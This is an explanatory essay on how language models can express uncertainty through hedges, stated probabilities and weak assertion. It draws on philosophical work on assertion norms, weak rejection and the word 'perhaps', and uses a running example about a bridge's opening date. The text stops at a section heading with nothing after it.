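# How language models should express uncertainty: hedges, stated probabilities and weak assertion

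## Five ways to answer when a claim is unsettled

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by prediction, so it will answer a question fluently whether or not its training settles the matter. Developers therefore have to decide how it should word its answer when the matter is unsettled. Much early research treated this as a problem of matching words to a confidence number. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) objected in *Navigating the Grey Area* that ordinary expressions of uncertainty also convey things a number can't, such as where the information came from and how far the speaker stands behind it. Philosophers had written a great deal about flat statements but surprisingly little about qualified ones, as Benton and van Elswyk (2020) pointed out in *Hedged Assertion*.

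Take an invented example. A user asks a model when an obscure bridge opened. Someone curious about the model's reliability then puts the same question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets 1874 six times, 1847 three times and 1784 once. The user sees only one answer, which might read in any of these ways:

- "It opened in 1874."
- "I think it opened in 1874."
- "I am 60% confident it opened in 1874."
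- "Perhaps it opened in 1874."
- "I don't know."

Real models do scatter like this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. (The truth need not be anywhere among the sampled answers, then, and the bridge may have opened in 1875.)

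### Where the ten answers come from

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It generates text one fragment at a time by computing a probability for every possible next fragment, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and adding it to the text. Suppose that after "It opened in", the fragment "18" has probability 0.9 and "17" has probability 0.1. After "18", the fragment "74" has probability 2/3 and "47" has probability 1/3. After "17", the fragment "84" is almost certain. The probability of "1874" is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, the probability of "1847" is 0.3, and the probability of "1784" is about 0.1. All ten conversations use the same model and differ only in the random draws.

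Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the program takes the most likely fragment at every step, which makes its output mostly deterministic, as Zhou and colleagues note. It would then answer the bridge question with 1874 ten times out of ten, even though the underlying probabilities are the same. Identical answers at that setting therefore don't show that the date is well founded, and measuring consistency requires leaving the randomness on.

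The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Models learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but the opening date of an obscure bridge follows no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to guessing pets' birthdays from photographs, which hold no information about the dates. A model whose training text mentioned the bridge once, or never, may have learned little more than that the answer should look like a nineteenth-century year. The paper gives a rough estimate of the resulting errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

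Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, turn counts like six, three and one into a measure. A model's intrinsic confidence in an answer $A$ is one minus the share of $k$ repeated samples that contradict it:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the sample $A_i$ contradicts $A$ and 0 when it doesn't. Four of the ten samples contradict "1874", so its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. The measure rightly ignores differences in wording, since "I think it was 1874" agrees with "It opened in 1874". Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the long-run rate. If that rate were exactly 60%, a batch of ten would contain four to eight answers of "1874" about 90% of the time. The example assumes that the long-run rate is also 60%.

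### What a speaker does with each answer

Picture a person giving the five answers, since whether a model can do what a person does with these sentences is itself in dispute.

A speech act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, guessing or warning. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have distinguished an assertion's content, the claim it presents, from its force, the way the speaker commits to that claim. "It opened in 1874", "Did it open in 1874?" and "Suppose it opened in 1874" have the same content but different force. Someone who says "If it opened in 1874, it is over 150 years old" also presents that content, but doesn't claim that it opened then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. An unqualified "It opened in 1874" is a strong assertion.

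"I think" is a hedge, an expression that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. Benton and van Elswyk call the use of a declarative sentence with such a qualification a hedged assertion, and leave open whether it is really an assertion or some other act. Linguists often also call words such as "about" and "roughly" hedges, but these make the claim itself less precise. Someone who says "It opened around 1874" may be fully committed to that claim, which would be true even if the opening was in 1875, while someone who says "I think it opened in 1874" is still giving an exact year, with weaker commitment.

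Some words can either hedge a claim or be part of it. Benton and van Elswyk show this with "probably", and their test also works for the bridge. Suppose someone asks when the bridge opened, and the reply is "It probably opened in 1874". Someone who objects "No, 1847" is disputing the date, so "probably" has worked as a hedge on it. If the question was instead which year the surviving records make probable, the same reply is a claim about probability, and the natural objection is that the records make 1874 quite improbable. In that case "probably" is part of what the speaker claims, and the claim is not hedged.

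A credence is a degree of belief, represented as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Taken at face value, "I am 60% confident it opened in 1874" is a credence report, which is a strong assertion about the speaker. Its truth depends on whether the speaker has that degree of belief, not on when the bridge opened, so it can be true even if the bridge opened in 1847.

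Most theorists who work with credences hold that a person's credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case should add up to 1. The sampling shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 do add up to 1, but they must, because every sample gives some answer. They also give 1875 a share of 0. A sensible archivist with the same three candidate dates would reserve some credence for a fourth, which is one reason to be cautious about calling the shares credences.

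A speaker is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so 60% of the answers they give at 60% confidence are correct. A single answer, such as that a bridge opened in 1874, can't show this, because it is either right or wrong. Testing calibration at 60% would take perhaps a hundred questions, each answered at that confidence, and a count of the correct answers. Calibrated numbers can still be useless. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to double-check.

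Speech acts also change the conversation they occur in. Common ground is what the participants in a conversation jointly accept for its purposes. The simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) is Stalnaker's, which treats common ground as the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that are consistent with what the participants have accepted. Before the model answers, the set includes worlds where the bridge opened in 1874, 1847, 1784 and many other years. If the user accepts "It opened in 1874", every world with another date drops out. Accepting a claim is weaker than believing it, so someone drafting a leaflet may accept 1874 for now while privately doubting it.

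If the user instead accepts "I am 60% confident it opened in 1874", they rule out only the worlds where the speaker's confidence is different, and every opening year remains possible. The user may then lean towards 1874, but that is a further inference, which depends on how reliable the speaker's confidence is about bridges. Accepting "I don't know" likewise rules out only the worlds where the speaker does know, without ruling out any opening year.

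"Perhaps it opened in 1874" is harder to classify. If 1874 was already a live possibility, the sentence may not rule out any possible world, yet the speaker seems to have contributed something. Benton and van Elswyk list "perhaps" among the hedges, with "apparently" and "reportedly". On a rival theory, it marks a separate speech act, weak assertion, whose essential effect is to prevent "it did not open in 1874" from being accepted.

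### Why the date may be unsettled

The tally of six, three and one shows that the answers vary, but not why. At least four different situations could produce it.

The model may lack the fact. The date is in a county archive, and it appeared in the training text once or not at all. Someone with access to the archive could look it up in a minute, and so could a model with a search tool if the archive is online. In similar cases, the model has all the information it needs but still can't work out the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the word was in the question and has only one D.

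The evidence may also conflict. A railway history gives 1874 and a plaque on the bridge gives 1847, perhaps because someone swapped two digits. More reading might not help. A model with a search tool can face this problem as easily as one without, since the sources it finds may disagree with each other or with what it learned in training. None of the five answers is ideal here. Giving both dates and their sources would be more useful.

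The question may also be underspecified. Suppose the bridge opened to carts in 1847 and to trains in 1874. Both dates are right, but for different questions. Changing the probability in "I am 60% confident it opened in 1874" wouldn't fix the answer, because the user hasn't specified which opening they mean. The model should ask, or give both dates and say what each refers to.

Finally, nobody may know the date, for example because the company's papers burned and no newspaper covered the opening. "I don't know" would be true, but the speaker could say more. "No record of the date survives" is a strong assertion, and it saves the user from searching the archive. More generally, OpenAI points out that some real-world questions are unanswerable for a model of any size, with or without search.

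Yona and colleagues conclude from these differences that a single confidence score is not enough, and that a model would have to trace where its uncertainty comes from and word its answer to match. "It depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall" can go with the same score, but a user would act differently on each. Their conclusion seems right, and it is a reason not to convert sampling shares directly into percentages. It is also hard to put into practice, because the ten samples alone don't show which of the four situations the model is in.

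### What is at stake in the choice

Factual tests of language models usually sort answers into right, wrong and abstained. OpenAI compared two of its 2025-era models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher. Kalai and colleagues blame accuracy-only scoring for much of models' confident guessing. If a correct answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, a model that is 60% sure of the answer "1874" earns 0.6 of a point on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

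The three-way sorting also has no category for the answers in the middle of the list. Suppose a user asks for the dates of a hundred bridges, and the model's intrinsic confidence in each date is 60% and calibrated. If the model asserts every date strongly, the user gets sixty right dates and forty wrong ones, with no sign that any are doubtful. If it always says "I don't know", it avoids the forty errors but also withholds the sixty correct dates. If it uses "I think", "60%" or "perhaps", the user gets all hundred dates, each with a warning. Yona and colleagues argue on these grounds that a model can express uncertainty instead of having to choose between answering and abstaining, and that a suitably hedged error shouldn't count as a hallucination (the usual word for a model's plausible falsehoods). The argument depends on readers taking the warning roughly as intended, and only experiments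 on readers can establish whether they do.

If warning the reader works well enough, a model still has to choose which warning to give and when. Hedges, stated probabilities and weak assertions differ in precision and in what they commit the speaker to, and there is no reason to expect one of them to suit a missing fact, a conflict between sources and an ambiguous question equally well.

"Perhaps it opened in 1874" might just be a vague credence report, something like "my credence in 1874 is not negligible". A developer could then replace it with a number whenever a good one was available, and lose nothing. But weak assertion might instead be an act of its own, in which the speaker keeps a possibility open in the conversation without describing anyone's state of mind. That would matter a good deal for language models, because a program with no degrees of belief to report might still be able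 to do that.

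## What hedges do to an assertion: the evidence from language

If adding "I think" to a statement of a date weakens the speaker's commitment to it, then stating the date without a hedge must express a stronger commitment. Benton and van Elswyk ask what that commitment is, how a hedge weakens it, and whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion. Nearly all the evidence consists of judgements about which short English sentences and dialogues sound right.

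Benton and van Elswyk sort hedges into two groups. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I think", "I suspect" and "if I'm not mistaken", signal that the speaker has only a weak attitude to the claim. Evidential hedges, such as "apparently" and "reportedly", point to a source of evidence that people usually regard as unreliable. They also count "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" as evidential, but these fit the group less well, because "perhaps" doesn't name any source, and on the theory of weak assertion it marks a separate speech act. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, cite a corpus of spoken American English in which "I think" accounted for 68% of attitudinal hedges, "I guess" for 29%, and "I believe" and "I suppose" for about 2% each.

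### The commitment behind a flat statement

A person can know a claim, believe it, guess it, or merely regard it as possible. Philosophers call these epistemic positions. The knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defended in 2000, is the proposed rule that one must assert a claim only if one knows it. Rival rules ask for less (belief, or reasonable belief) or for something else, such as certainty or truth. Benton and van Elswyk think the following pattern favours knowledge:

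- "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" is fine.
- "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" is not.
- "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" is odd.
- "Jane left the party, I know" is odd too, and sounds redundant.

The second sentence is a version of Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It could be true, since Jane may have left without the speaker knowing, but it sounds like a contradiction. The knowledge norm explains why. By saying flatly that Jane left, the speaker presents themselves as knowing it, then says they don't. The hedge in the first sentence removes the conflict because the speaker never claims to know. In the third sentence the speaker does claim to know, so they had no reason to hedge. In the fourth, "I know" repeats what the flat statement already conveyed.

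Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle add a test for weaker rules. Suppose that flat assertion required only reasonable belief. Then "The talk was about population ethics, I reasonably believe" should commit the speaker to just as much as "The talk was about population ethics", but it sounds weaker. They expect the same result for any position short of knowledge. They admit that the test fails against a rule requiring only truth, since "It's true that the talk was about population ethics" is not noticeably weaker than the flat version. They suspect that this is because "true" adds so little. The test also doesn't distinguish a knowledge rule from a stronger one, such as a rule requiring certainty.

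These data, though, bear more directly on what a speaker conveys than on what a rule requires of the speaker. Van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, therefore starts from a more modest hypothesis, that a speaker who uses an unhedged declarative sentence signals by default that they know what it states. He takes no side on whether the signal comes from the act of asserting or from a silent element in the grammar.

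### When a word is a hedge

Whether "probably" hedges a reply depends on the question. "Jane probably left" is hedged as a reply to "Who left?" but not to "Who probably left?" Van Elswyk tests this by putting "I don't know" before the reply. Someone asked "Which plant wilted?" can say "I don't know. But probably the monstera wilted." If the question is "Which plant probably wilted?", they can't sensibly say "I don't know. But the monstera probably wilted." Verbs such as "think", auxiliaries such as "might" and adjectives such as "likely" behave the same way.

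His explanation, the positional theory, turns on how a reply connects to what came before it. "Probably the monstera wilted" offers two things that the next speaker can pick up: the whole claim about probability, and the smaller claim inside it, that the monstera wilted. The word "probably" hedges the smaller claim when three conditions hold:

- it indicates a position weaker than knowledge,
- it is what tells the hearer who stands behind the smaller claim, and in what position,
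- the smaller claim is what connects the reply to the earlier conversation, for instance by answering the question.

By default, an assertion signals that the speaker knows what they are saying is true. A hedge such as "might" replaces that signal with a weaker one. Hedges also occur inside questions and in clauses governed by other verbs. In "Might the bridge have opened earlier?", for example, "might" is part of what the questioner is asking about. This is hard to explain on an older view that treated hedges purely as markers of an assertion's force.

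The weaker position can be someone else's. "I don't know. But Theresa said that the monstera wilted" passes the test, so "Theresa said" can hedge. By the same reasoning, "A local historian said it opened in 1874" hedges the bridge's opening date without stating how confident the speaker is. Such attribution is useful when sources conflict, because the user learns who made each claim.

By van Elswyk's conditions, whether a stated probability is a hedge depends on the question. If the user asked when the bridge opened, "I am 60% confident" is a hedge in the answer "I am 60% confident it opened in 1874", because the date answers the question and the hedge indicates a position short of knowledge. If the user had asked how confident the speaker was, the same sentence would be a full-strength answer. So one can't sort answers into hedges and probability statements by wording alone, and a count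 of words like "might" and "probably" will include some that don't hedge anything.

### Less responsibility, and perhaps a different act

Benton and van Elswyk hypothesize that the weaker the position a speaker represents themselves as having, the less they are responsible for. They call this the responsibility–position link. One explanation draws on Williamson's view that asserting is like giving an order. Someone who gives an order represents themselves as having the authority to give it, and someone who asserts a claim represents themselves as having the authority that comes with knowing it. Someone who says "I believe" claims less authority, and that claim is easier to live up to.

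Other philosophers, such as John MacFarlane, say that to assert something is essentially to take on a commitment, for example to defend the claim when somebody challenges it. On this view, that the speaker seems to know or believe the claim is a side effect of normal conversation. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that this can explain hedging, because a hedge would change the side effect and leave the commitment as it was. But a commitment theorist could say that a hedge directly changes which challenges the speaker has to answer. Van Elswyk's own data fit that quite well. After "Probably, the corgi splooted" (lay flat on its belly with its legs out), "How do you know that?" is out of place, but "Why is that probable for you?" is fine.

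Whether a hedged sentence is still an assertion depends on how speech acts are classified. On the traditional view, asserting is one of several acts, along with guessing, conjecturing, predicting and reporting, and each goes with its own epistemic position. Someone who says "Jane, I guess, left the party" is therefore guessing, not asserting. Defenders of the knowledge norm, which holds that speakers should assert only what they know, need a distinction like this. A speaker who merely guesses that Jane left does nothing wrong, but would break the norm if the sentence counted as an assertion that she left.

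McKinnon proposes a looser rule, on which speakers may assert whatever they have supportive reasons for. Hedged statements can then be assertions too, but it becomes unclear what the speaker was hedging against. Sanford Goldberg suggested to Benton and van Elswyk that hedged statements might be assertions "by courtesy", made by a cooperative speaker who openly falls short of the usual standard. They reply that announcing a breach of a rule doesn't excuse it. They offer the knowledge norm combined with the traditional view as one possible solution, without settling on it, and note that it might lead to as many kinds of speech act as there are positions a speaker can occupy.

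### What a hearer may believe

So far the evidence concerns speakers. For a model's users, what matters more is what they may conclude from a hedged answer. Van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, proposes a single rule for flat and hedged statements alike, the positional norm: use a declarative sentence only if you are in the position that you signal with it. For a flat statement, this comes to the same thing as the knowledge norm. A hearer who can presume that speakers follow the rule may then adopt, on the strength of the statement alone, an attitude up to the strength of the one signalled, but no stronger. Applied to the bridge, it gives:

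| Answer to "When did it open?" | Position the speaker signals, and must have | Strongest response open to the user |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1874." | Knows it | Belief, which the user may presume is knowledge |
| "It opened in 1874, I think." | Thinks it | Thinking it |
| "I guess it opened in 1874." | Guesses it | Guessing it |
| "It probably opened in 1874." | Finds it probable | On one account of "probably", a credence above 0.5 |
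| "It is possible that it opened in 1874." | Finds it possible | Treating 1874 as a live possibility |

A user with other evidence may draw a stronger conclusion than the hedged statement alone supports. For example, someone who knows that a friend says "probably" even when the friend is certain can discount the hedge.

The rule also determines who has to defend the claim later. Suppose a user hears "It is possible that it opened in 1874", prints "opened in 1874" in a leaflet, and gets a letter asking how they know. The user can't refer the letter-writer to the original speaker, who never claimed to know, but could have done so if the speaker had said flatly that it opened in 1874.

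Van Elswyk thinks hedges exist because of this benefit to hearers. Without hedges, a speaker who lacked knowledge would have to stay silent or pretend to know. A model that is only allowed to answer flatly or say "I don't know" faces nearly the same choice with the hundred bridges.

Under the positional norm, a speaker must not signal a stronger position than they have, but they may signal a weaker one. Someone who knows the date also thinks it, so "I think it opened in 1874" complies. People use this freedom to be polite, or to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Van Elswyk calls such hedging strategic and points out that it disadvantages the hearer, who comes away with a weaker attitude than the speaker could have given them. A model that put "I think" before everything would do the same to its users, and would also annoy them. Such understatement may still violate other norms, since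 "I think" usually suggests that the speaker doesn't know. The positional norm is itself a proposal about how people behave, and van Elswyk notes that the norms around hedging haven't been studied experimentally as carefully as the knowledge norm.

### The case that flat assertion is weak

All of this assumes that a flat statement is strong, which Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) deny in *Assertion is Weak*. They argue that a speaker may sometimes flatly assert a claim without knowing it or being sure of it, and even with a rational credence below 0.5.

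Liam's friend John is bringing takeaway. Liam thinks it is 55% likely to be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian. That's his favourite, after all." His answer seems perfectly ordinary. In a second example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Mandelkern and Dorst find "It'll be Claire" acceptable as an answer to "Who do you think is going to win?", although her chance is only one in four. They admit that some readers who accept the first case balk at this one.

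Many of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples are about the future, where everyone knows that certainty is rare, but one is about the past. A quiz show contestant admits to having no idea when the Seven Years' War began, beyond the century. The host insists on a guess, and the contestant replies, "Ok, hm. The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.) They find nothing wrong with the reply, although the contestant has just denied knowing the answer.

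They also draw evidence from how people ask for and report assertions. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a standard way to get someone to say "Joe will win", but "What are you certain of about the election?" is a strange one. After Liam says that John will bring Indian food, a listener can naturally report that Liam thinks so, but not that Liam is certain or takes himself to know. It would be ordinary to ask Liam "Are you sure?" but peculiar to ask "Do you think that?" We would expect these patterns if assertion required only belief.

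Moore's paradox, which seems to be the obvious objection to weak assertion, can be used as evidence against the knowledge norm. The contestant can say "The war started in 1760" when told to guess, and can say "I don't know whether the war started in 1760" when asked about that, but can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If the combined sentence were bad because it broke the knowledge norm, the guess on its own would be just as bad, so something else must explain the paradox.

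Mandelkern and Dorst propose instead that speakers should say what they believe, where belief is itself weak. On their view, belief and assertion both trade accuracy against informativeness, so a claim with weak support can be worth making if it is informative enough. Suppose the speaker's credences about when the bridge opened match the ten samples, with 0.6 in 1874, 0.3 in 1847 and 0.1 in 1784. "It opened in the nineteenth century" is then 90% likely to be true and "It opened in 1874" only 60%, but a user who wanted the year learns much more from the second if it is right. A speaker who cared only about accuracy would say "It opened at some point", which is true but doesn't help the user.

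### The reply, and where the two sides really differ

In a published reply, defenders of the knowledge norm first dispute the verdict on the quiz show. They report that the people they consulted preferred "My guess is that the war started in 1760" to the flat version, as one would expect if the flat version signals knowledge that the contestant has just denied having. On "What do you think?", they say that a flat answer gives the questioner something stronger than they asked for, much as someone asked what time they think it is may check a watch and state the time. This explanation works well for a speaker who knows the answer, but it doesn't help much with an election that nobody can call. In that case, the defenders again say that people prefer the version with "I think".

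Informal polling won't settle whether a flat assertion requires more than belief, since each side relies on its own intuitions. A sharper test is to explain why "I think it opened in 1874" sounds weaker than "It opened in 1874". If both require only belief, the speaker seems equally committed either way. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that "I think" suggests the speaker doesn't know, because they could have said "I know" and didn't, while the flat sentence carries no such suggestion. An example from Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle challenges this answer, although they didn't offer it as a reply. "The talk was about population ethics, or so I think, at least" still sounds hedged, even though it leaves open whether the speaker knows, since "at least" plausibly cancels the suggestion. This judgement is delicate, but if it holds, the hedge does more than suggest that the speaker doesn't know, and the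 flat statement commits the speaker to more than the hedged one does.

Part of the disagreement is about what to call an assertion. Benton and van Elswyk can classify Liam's prediction and the contestant's reply as other acts, governed by weaker rules. Mandelkern and Dorst are willing to say "sayings" instead of "assertions", but they object that if real assertions can be identified only by the strong rule that governs them, the claim that assertion is strong becomes true by definition. Their objection seems fair, but it doesn't answer the more practical question of what a hearer may conclude from an unhedged sentence when nobody has asked for a guess.

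### A flat answer at 60%

Suppose that a model can make assertions, which philosophers dispute, and that its rational credence that the opening year was 1874 is 60%. The model tells the user, "It opened in 1874."

Under the knowledge norm, stating the date flatly is wrong even if the bridge did open in 1874, because a speaker with so little evidence doesn't know it. All hundred flat answers about the bridges break the norm, including the sixty correct ones. On van Elswyk's account, the model also signals a stronger position than it has, and so invites the user to believe the date, presume that the belief is knowledge, and pass it on. Adding "I think" or "probably" would have been an honest alternative.

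On Mandelkern and Dorst's view, the flat answer may be acceptable, since the model's 60% credence is higher than Liam's 55% and the exact year is informative. But they don't claim that such an answer is acceptable everywhere. Standards vary with context, and a witness under oath, for example, would be ill-advised to say whatever they merely think. In Mandelkern and Dorst's most convincing cases, both parties already know that the speaker can't be sure. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a bridge will often assume that the date is on record and that the program has learned it. Unless the user knows that this assumption may be wrong, even a defender of weak assertion has good reason to want a hedge here.

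The two views differ more clearly when the user says "Just give me your best guess." Mandelkern and Dorst would then accept a flat "It opened in 1874", while their opponents would still prefer "My guess is 1874". On the weak view, a flat answer tells the user only that the speaker thinks so, and the same words fit a date the model is 60% sure of and one it is 99% sure of. To show the user that the second date is reliable, the model has to add something, such as how sure it is or where the date comes from.

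## Weak assertion: the linguistic evidence and the logic

On van Elswyk's account of hedges, someone who says "Perhaps it opened in 1874" does the same kind of thing as someone who says "I think it opened in 1874", only from a weaker position. Incurvati and Schlöder (2019), in *Weak Assertion*, instead treat "perhaps" as the mark of a separate speech act, weak assertion, and work out a logic for it. Their theory grew out of an older dispute about the word "no".

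### Saying no without claiming the opposite

Frege held that rejecting a claim is just asserting its negation. Schlöder's *Assertion and Rejection* explains Frege's argument with an inference about a murder. Suppose that if the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit the murder. We answer "no" to "Was he in Berlin?" and therefore "no" to "Did he commit the murder?" If the first "no" asserts that he was not in Berlin, this is modus ponens, the step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". If "no" is a different kind of act, it doesn't match the "if" clause, and logicians need extra rules, which Frege preferred to do without, to explain why the inference works.

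Timothy Smiley in 1996 and Ian Rumfitt in 2000 thought the extra rules were worth having. They treated asserting p as asking oneself whether p and answering "yes", and rejecting p as answering "no", with neither answer more basic than the other. They concluded that words such as "not" get their meaning from rules for both asserting and rejecting, a view called bilateralism.

It appeals mostly to philosophers who think that rules of inference fix what logical words mean. They need some limit on which rules can do this, because of a problem Arthur Prior raised in 1960. He invented a word, "tonk", whose rules let you infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so that anything follows from anything. A common remedy is to require that the rules for introducing a word balance the rules for drawing conclusions from it. The usual rules for classical negation seem to fail this requirement in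 a logic that contains only assertions, but they can meet it if the logic also contains rejection.

Smiley and Rumfitt still agreed with Frege that rejecting p and asserting not-p support the same inferences. Incurvati and Schlöder (2017), in *Weak Rejection*, deny this. Someone asks "Is Franz here?" and gets the reply "No, not as far as I know." On Incurvati and Schlöder's reading, this reply is a weak rejection, in which the speaker declines to accept that Franz is here but doesn't claim that he isn't.

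Their example adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice is clearer than the Franz example, where many people would hear the reply as a cautious claim that Franz is somewhere else. Alice says that X or Y will win the election, and Bob answers, "No, X or Y or Z will win." Bob rejects Alice's claim without asserting its negation, which would commit him to predicting a win for Z. Schlöder adds the example of a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. A speaker who answers "Will it lose?" with "No! I don't know that" is plainly not predicting that the ticket will win.

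Imogen Dickie argued that rejections are too varied to be useful in reasoning. You can reject "Homer wrote the *Iliad*" because you think someone else wrote it, or because you think Homer never existed. Incurvati and Schlöder reply that even weak rejections can serve as premises. Suppose Franz is chairing today's seminar, so that if there is a seminar, he is here. Someone asked whether Franz is here answers, "No, not as far as I know." Asked whether there will be a seminar, they can then answer "no" again. The inference works as long as the second "no" is also weak, because the speaker has no grounds for asserting that the seminar is off.

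On this account, weak rejections all keep a claim out of the common ground. A claim enters the common ground only if everyone accepts it, so participants in a conversation need some way to withhold acceptance. Asserting the negation would do more than that, since it proposes a new claim.

Huw Price also argues that no assertion could replace rejection. Suppose you point at some berries, say "These are edible" and reach for one. I reply "These are poisonous." If you don't see that the two claims conflict, you may conclude that the berries are both edible and poisonous. You could accept any other assertion I try, even "These are not edible", without giving up your own. I need an act that registers that something is wrong with what you said. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that understanding "not" involves more than being able to add negative claims to a list.

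### Four observations about "perhaps"

If weak rejection keeps a claim out of the common ground, there could be a matching act that keeps out the claim's negation. Incurvati and Schlöder think that English speakers perform it with "perhaps". This requires "perhaps" to change a sentence's force and leave its content alone. They agree with most linguists that "might" changes the content. The two words are easy to confuse, because one can say "Perhaps it is raining" in exactly the circumstances in which one can say "It might be raining". They come apart in more complicated sentences:

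- "Suppose it might be raining" is acceptable, but "Suppose perhaps it is raining" is odd.
- "If it might be raining, I'd better take an umbrella" is fine, but "If perhaps it is raining, I'd better take an umbrella" is not.
- "Every day it might be raining" makes sense, but "Every day perhaps it is raining" doesn't.

Speakers don't claim what they put in an "if" clause, so a word that only modifies a claim's force would have no effect there, and we would expect it to sound wrong. "Might" sounds right in an "if" clause, so it must be part of the clause's content.

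The evidence about "suppose" is shakier than the evidence about "if". Joshua Crabill judged "Suppose it might be raining" unacceptable. Incurvati and Schlöder answer him with published sentences, including a *New York Times* report that biologists "supposed it might be a gene" that made cells lose control of their growth. But "supposed" there means something like "conjectured", whereas Crabill's example invites the reader to suppose something for the sake of argument.

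"Perhaps" can be embedded in some constructions. "If it is going to rain, perhaps we should stay in" is good English. Incurvati and Schlöder point out that "frankly" can go in the same place, and nobody thinks that "frankly" is part of what the sentence claims. They analyse the whole sentence as a suggestion made on the condition that it will rain. "Ann thinks that perhaps it opened in 1874" looks harder for them to explain, since "perhaps" seems to be part of what Ann thinks. They would have to treat the sentence as a report of the attitude that a weak assertion expresses.

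Unlike "frankly", "perhaps" does more than comment on the speaker's own speech act. Someone who says "Frankly, it opened in 1874" has asserted that it did, while someone who says "Perhaps it opened in 1874" has not. Commenting adverbs also don't combine well with each other ("Frankly, fortunately, it is raining"), but "frankly" and "perhaps" do, as in a BBC report's "Frankly it's perhaps now too late." On Incurvati and Schlöder's analysis, "perhaps" turns the assertion into a weaker act, and "frankly" comments on that act.

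Questions provide a third kind of evidence. The natural way to say yes to "Is it perhaps resin?", an example from a corpus of British English, is "Yes, it is." "Yes, perhaps it is" sounds like mockery, and "Yes, but perhaps it is something else" is worse. So the questioner was asking whether it is resin, and "perhaps" only made the question tentative. But the natural way to say yes to "Might it be resin?" is "Yes, it might be", and one can add "but it might be something else". So "might" is part of what the questioner was asking, which agrees with van Elswyk's point about hedges inside questions. Incurvati and Schlöder admit that these are preferences rather than sharp boundaries.

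Finally, adding "perhaps" to a command turns it into a suggestion with the same content, as when "Check with the Seahawks" becomes "Perhaps check with the Seahawks". Since a command isn't true or false, it is hard to see what claim "perhaps" could be qualifying, unless the second sentence is short for "Perhaps you should check with the Seahawks".

Together these observations make a good case that "perhaps" and "might" work differently. They don't yet establish what a speaker does by saying "perhaps".

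### Four acts and the common ground

Incurvati and Schlöder answer that question by describing four acts, each with its own effect on the common ground. Let p be the claim that the bridge opened in 1874.

| Act | Sign | Example | Effect on the common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong assertion | $+p$ | "It opened in 1874." | Proposes adding p |
| Strong rejection | $+\neg p$ | "It did not open in 1874." | Proposes adding not-p |
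| Weak assertion | $\oplus p$ | "Perhaps it opened in 1874." | Keeps not-p out |
| Weak rejection | $\ominus p$ | "No, it might have been 1847." | Keeps p out |

Strong rejection has no sign of its own because it has the same consequences as asserting the negation.

Their evidence for the third row is that a speaker can't cancel the effect. Nobody can say "Perhaps X or Y will win. In fact, neither of them will." So keeping the negative claim out is part of what "perhaps" does, not just something a hearer might infer. Bob's reply, "No, X or Y or Z will win", suggests that X and Y are still in the running, but he can cancel that suggestion by adding "In fact, Z will." The doubt that "might" usually conveys can also be cancelled, as in "It might be raining; in fact, it is raining."

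This also explains what a speaker contributes by saying "Perhaps it opened in 1874" when 1874 was already a live possibility. The speaker has taken a public position, even though the remark rules out no possible worlds. Anyone who then proposes that the bridge didn't open in 1874 can't assume that everyone will accept that.

"Keeping out" can be temporary. Suppose Alice can't find her keys. Bob says that they might be in the car, and she answers, "No, they are not in the car. I just checked." Bob will presumably accept her correction. On the standard theory, his remark meant that some body of knowledge was compatible with the keys being in the car, but it is difficult to say whose knowledge. If it was Bob's own, he was right and Alice had no reason to say no. If it included what Alice knew, he wasn't entitled to make the remark. Incurvati and Schlöder hold that Alice and Bob disagree about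 whether "the keys are not in the car" should enter the common ground.

Schlöder supports this with a variation. Had Bob said "For all I know, the keys are in the car", it would have been odd for Alice to reply "No, you're wrong! I checked the car." So "might" isn't just a way of describing the limits of one's own knowledge. (Whether it expresses a degree of belief is a separate question.)

### The rules for reasoning with "perhaps"

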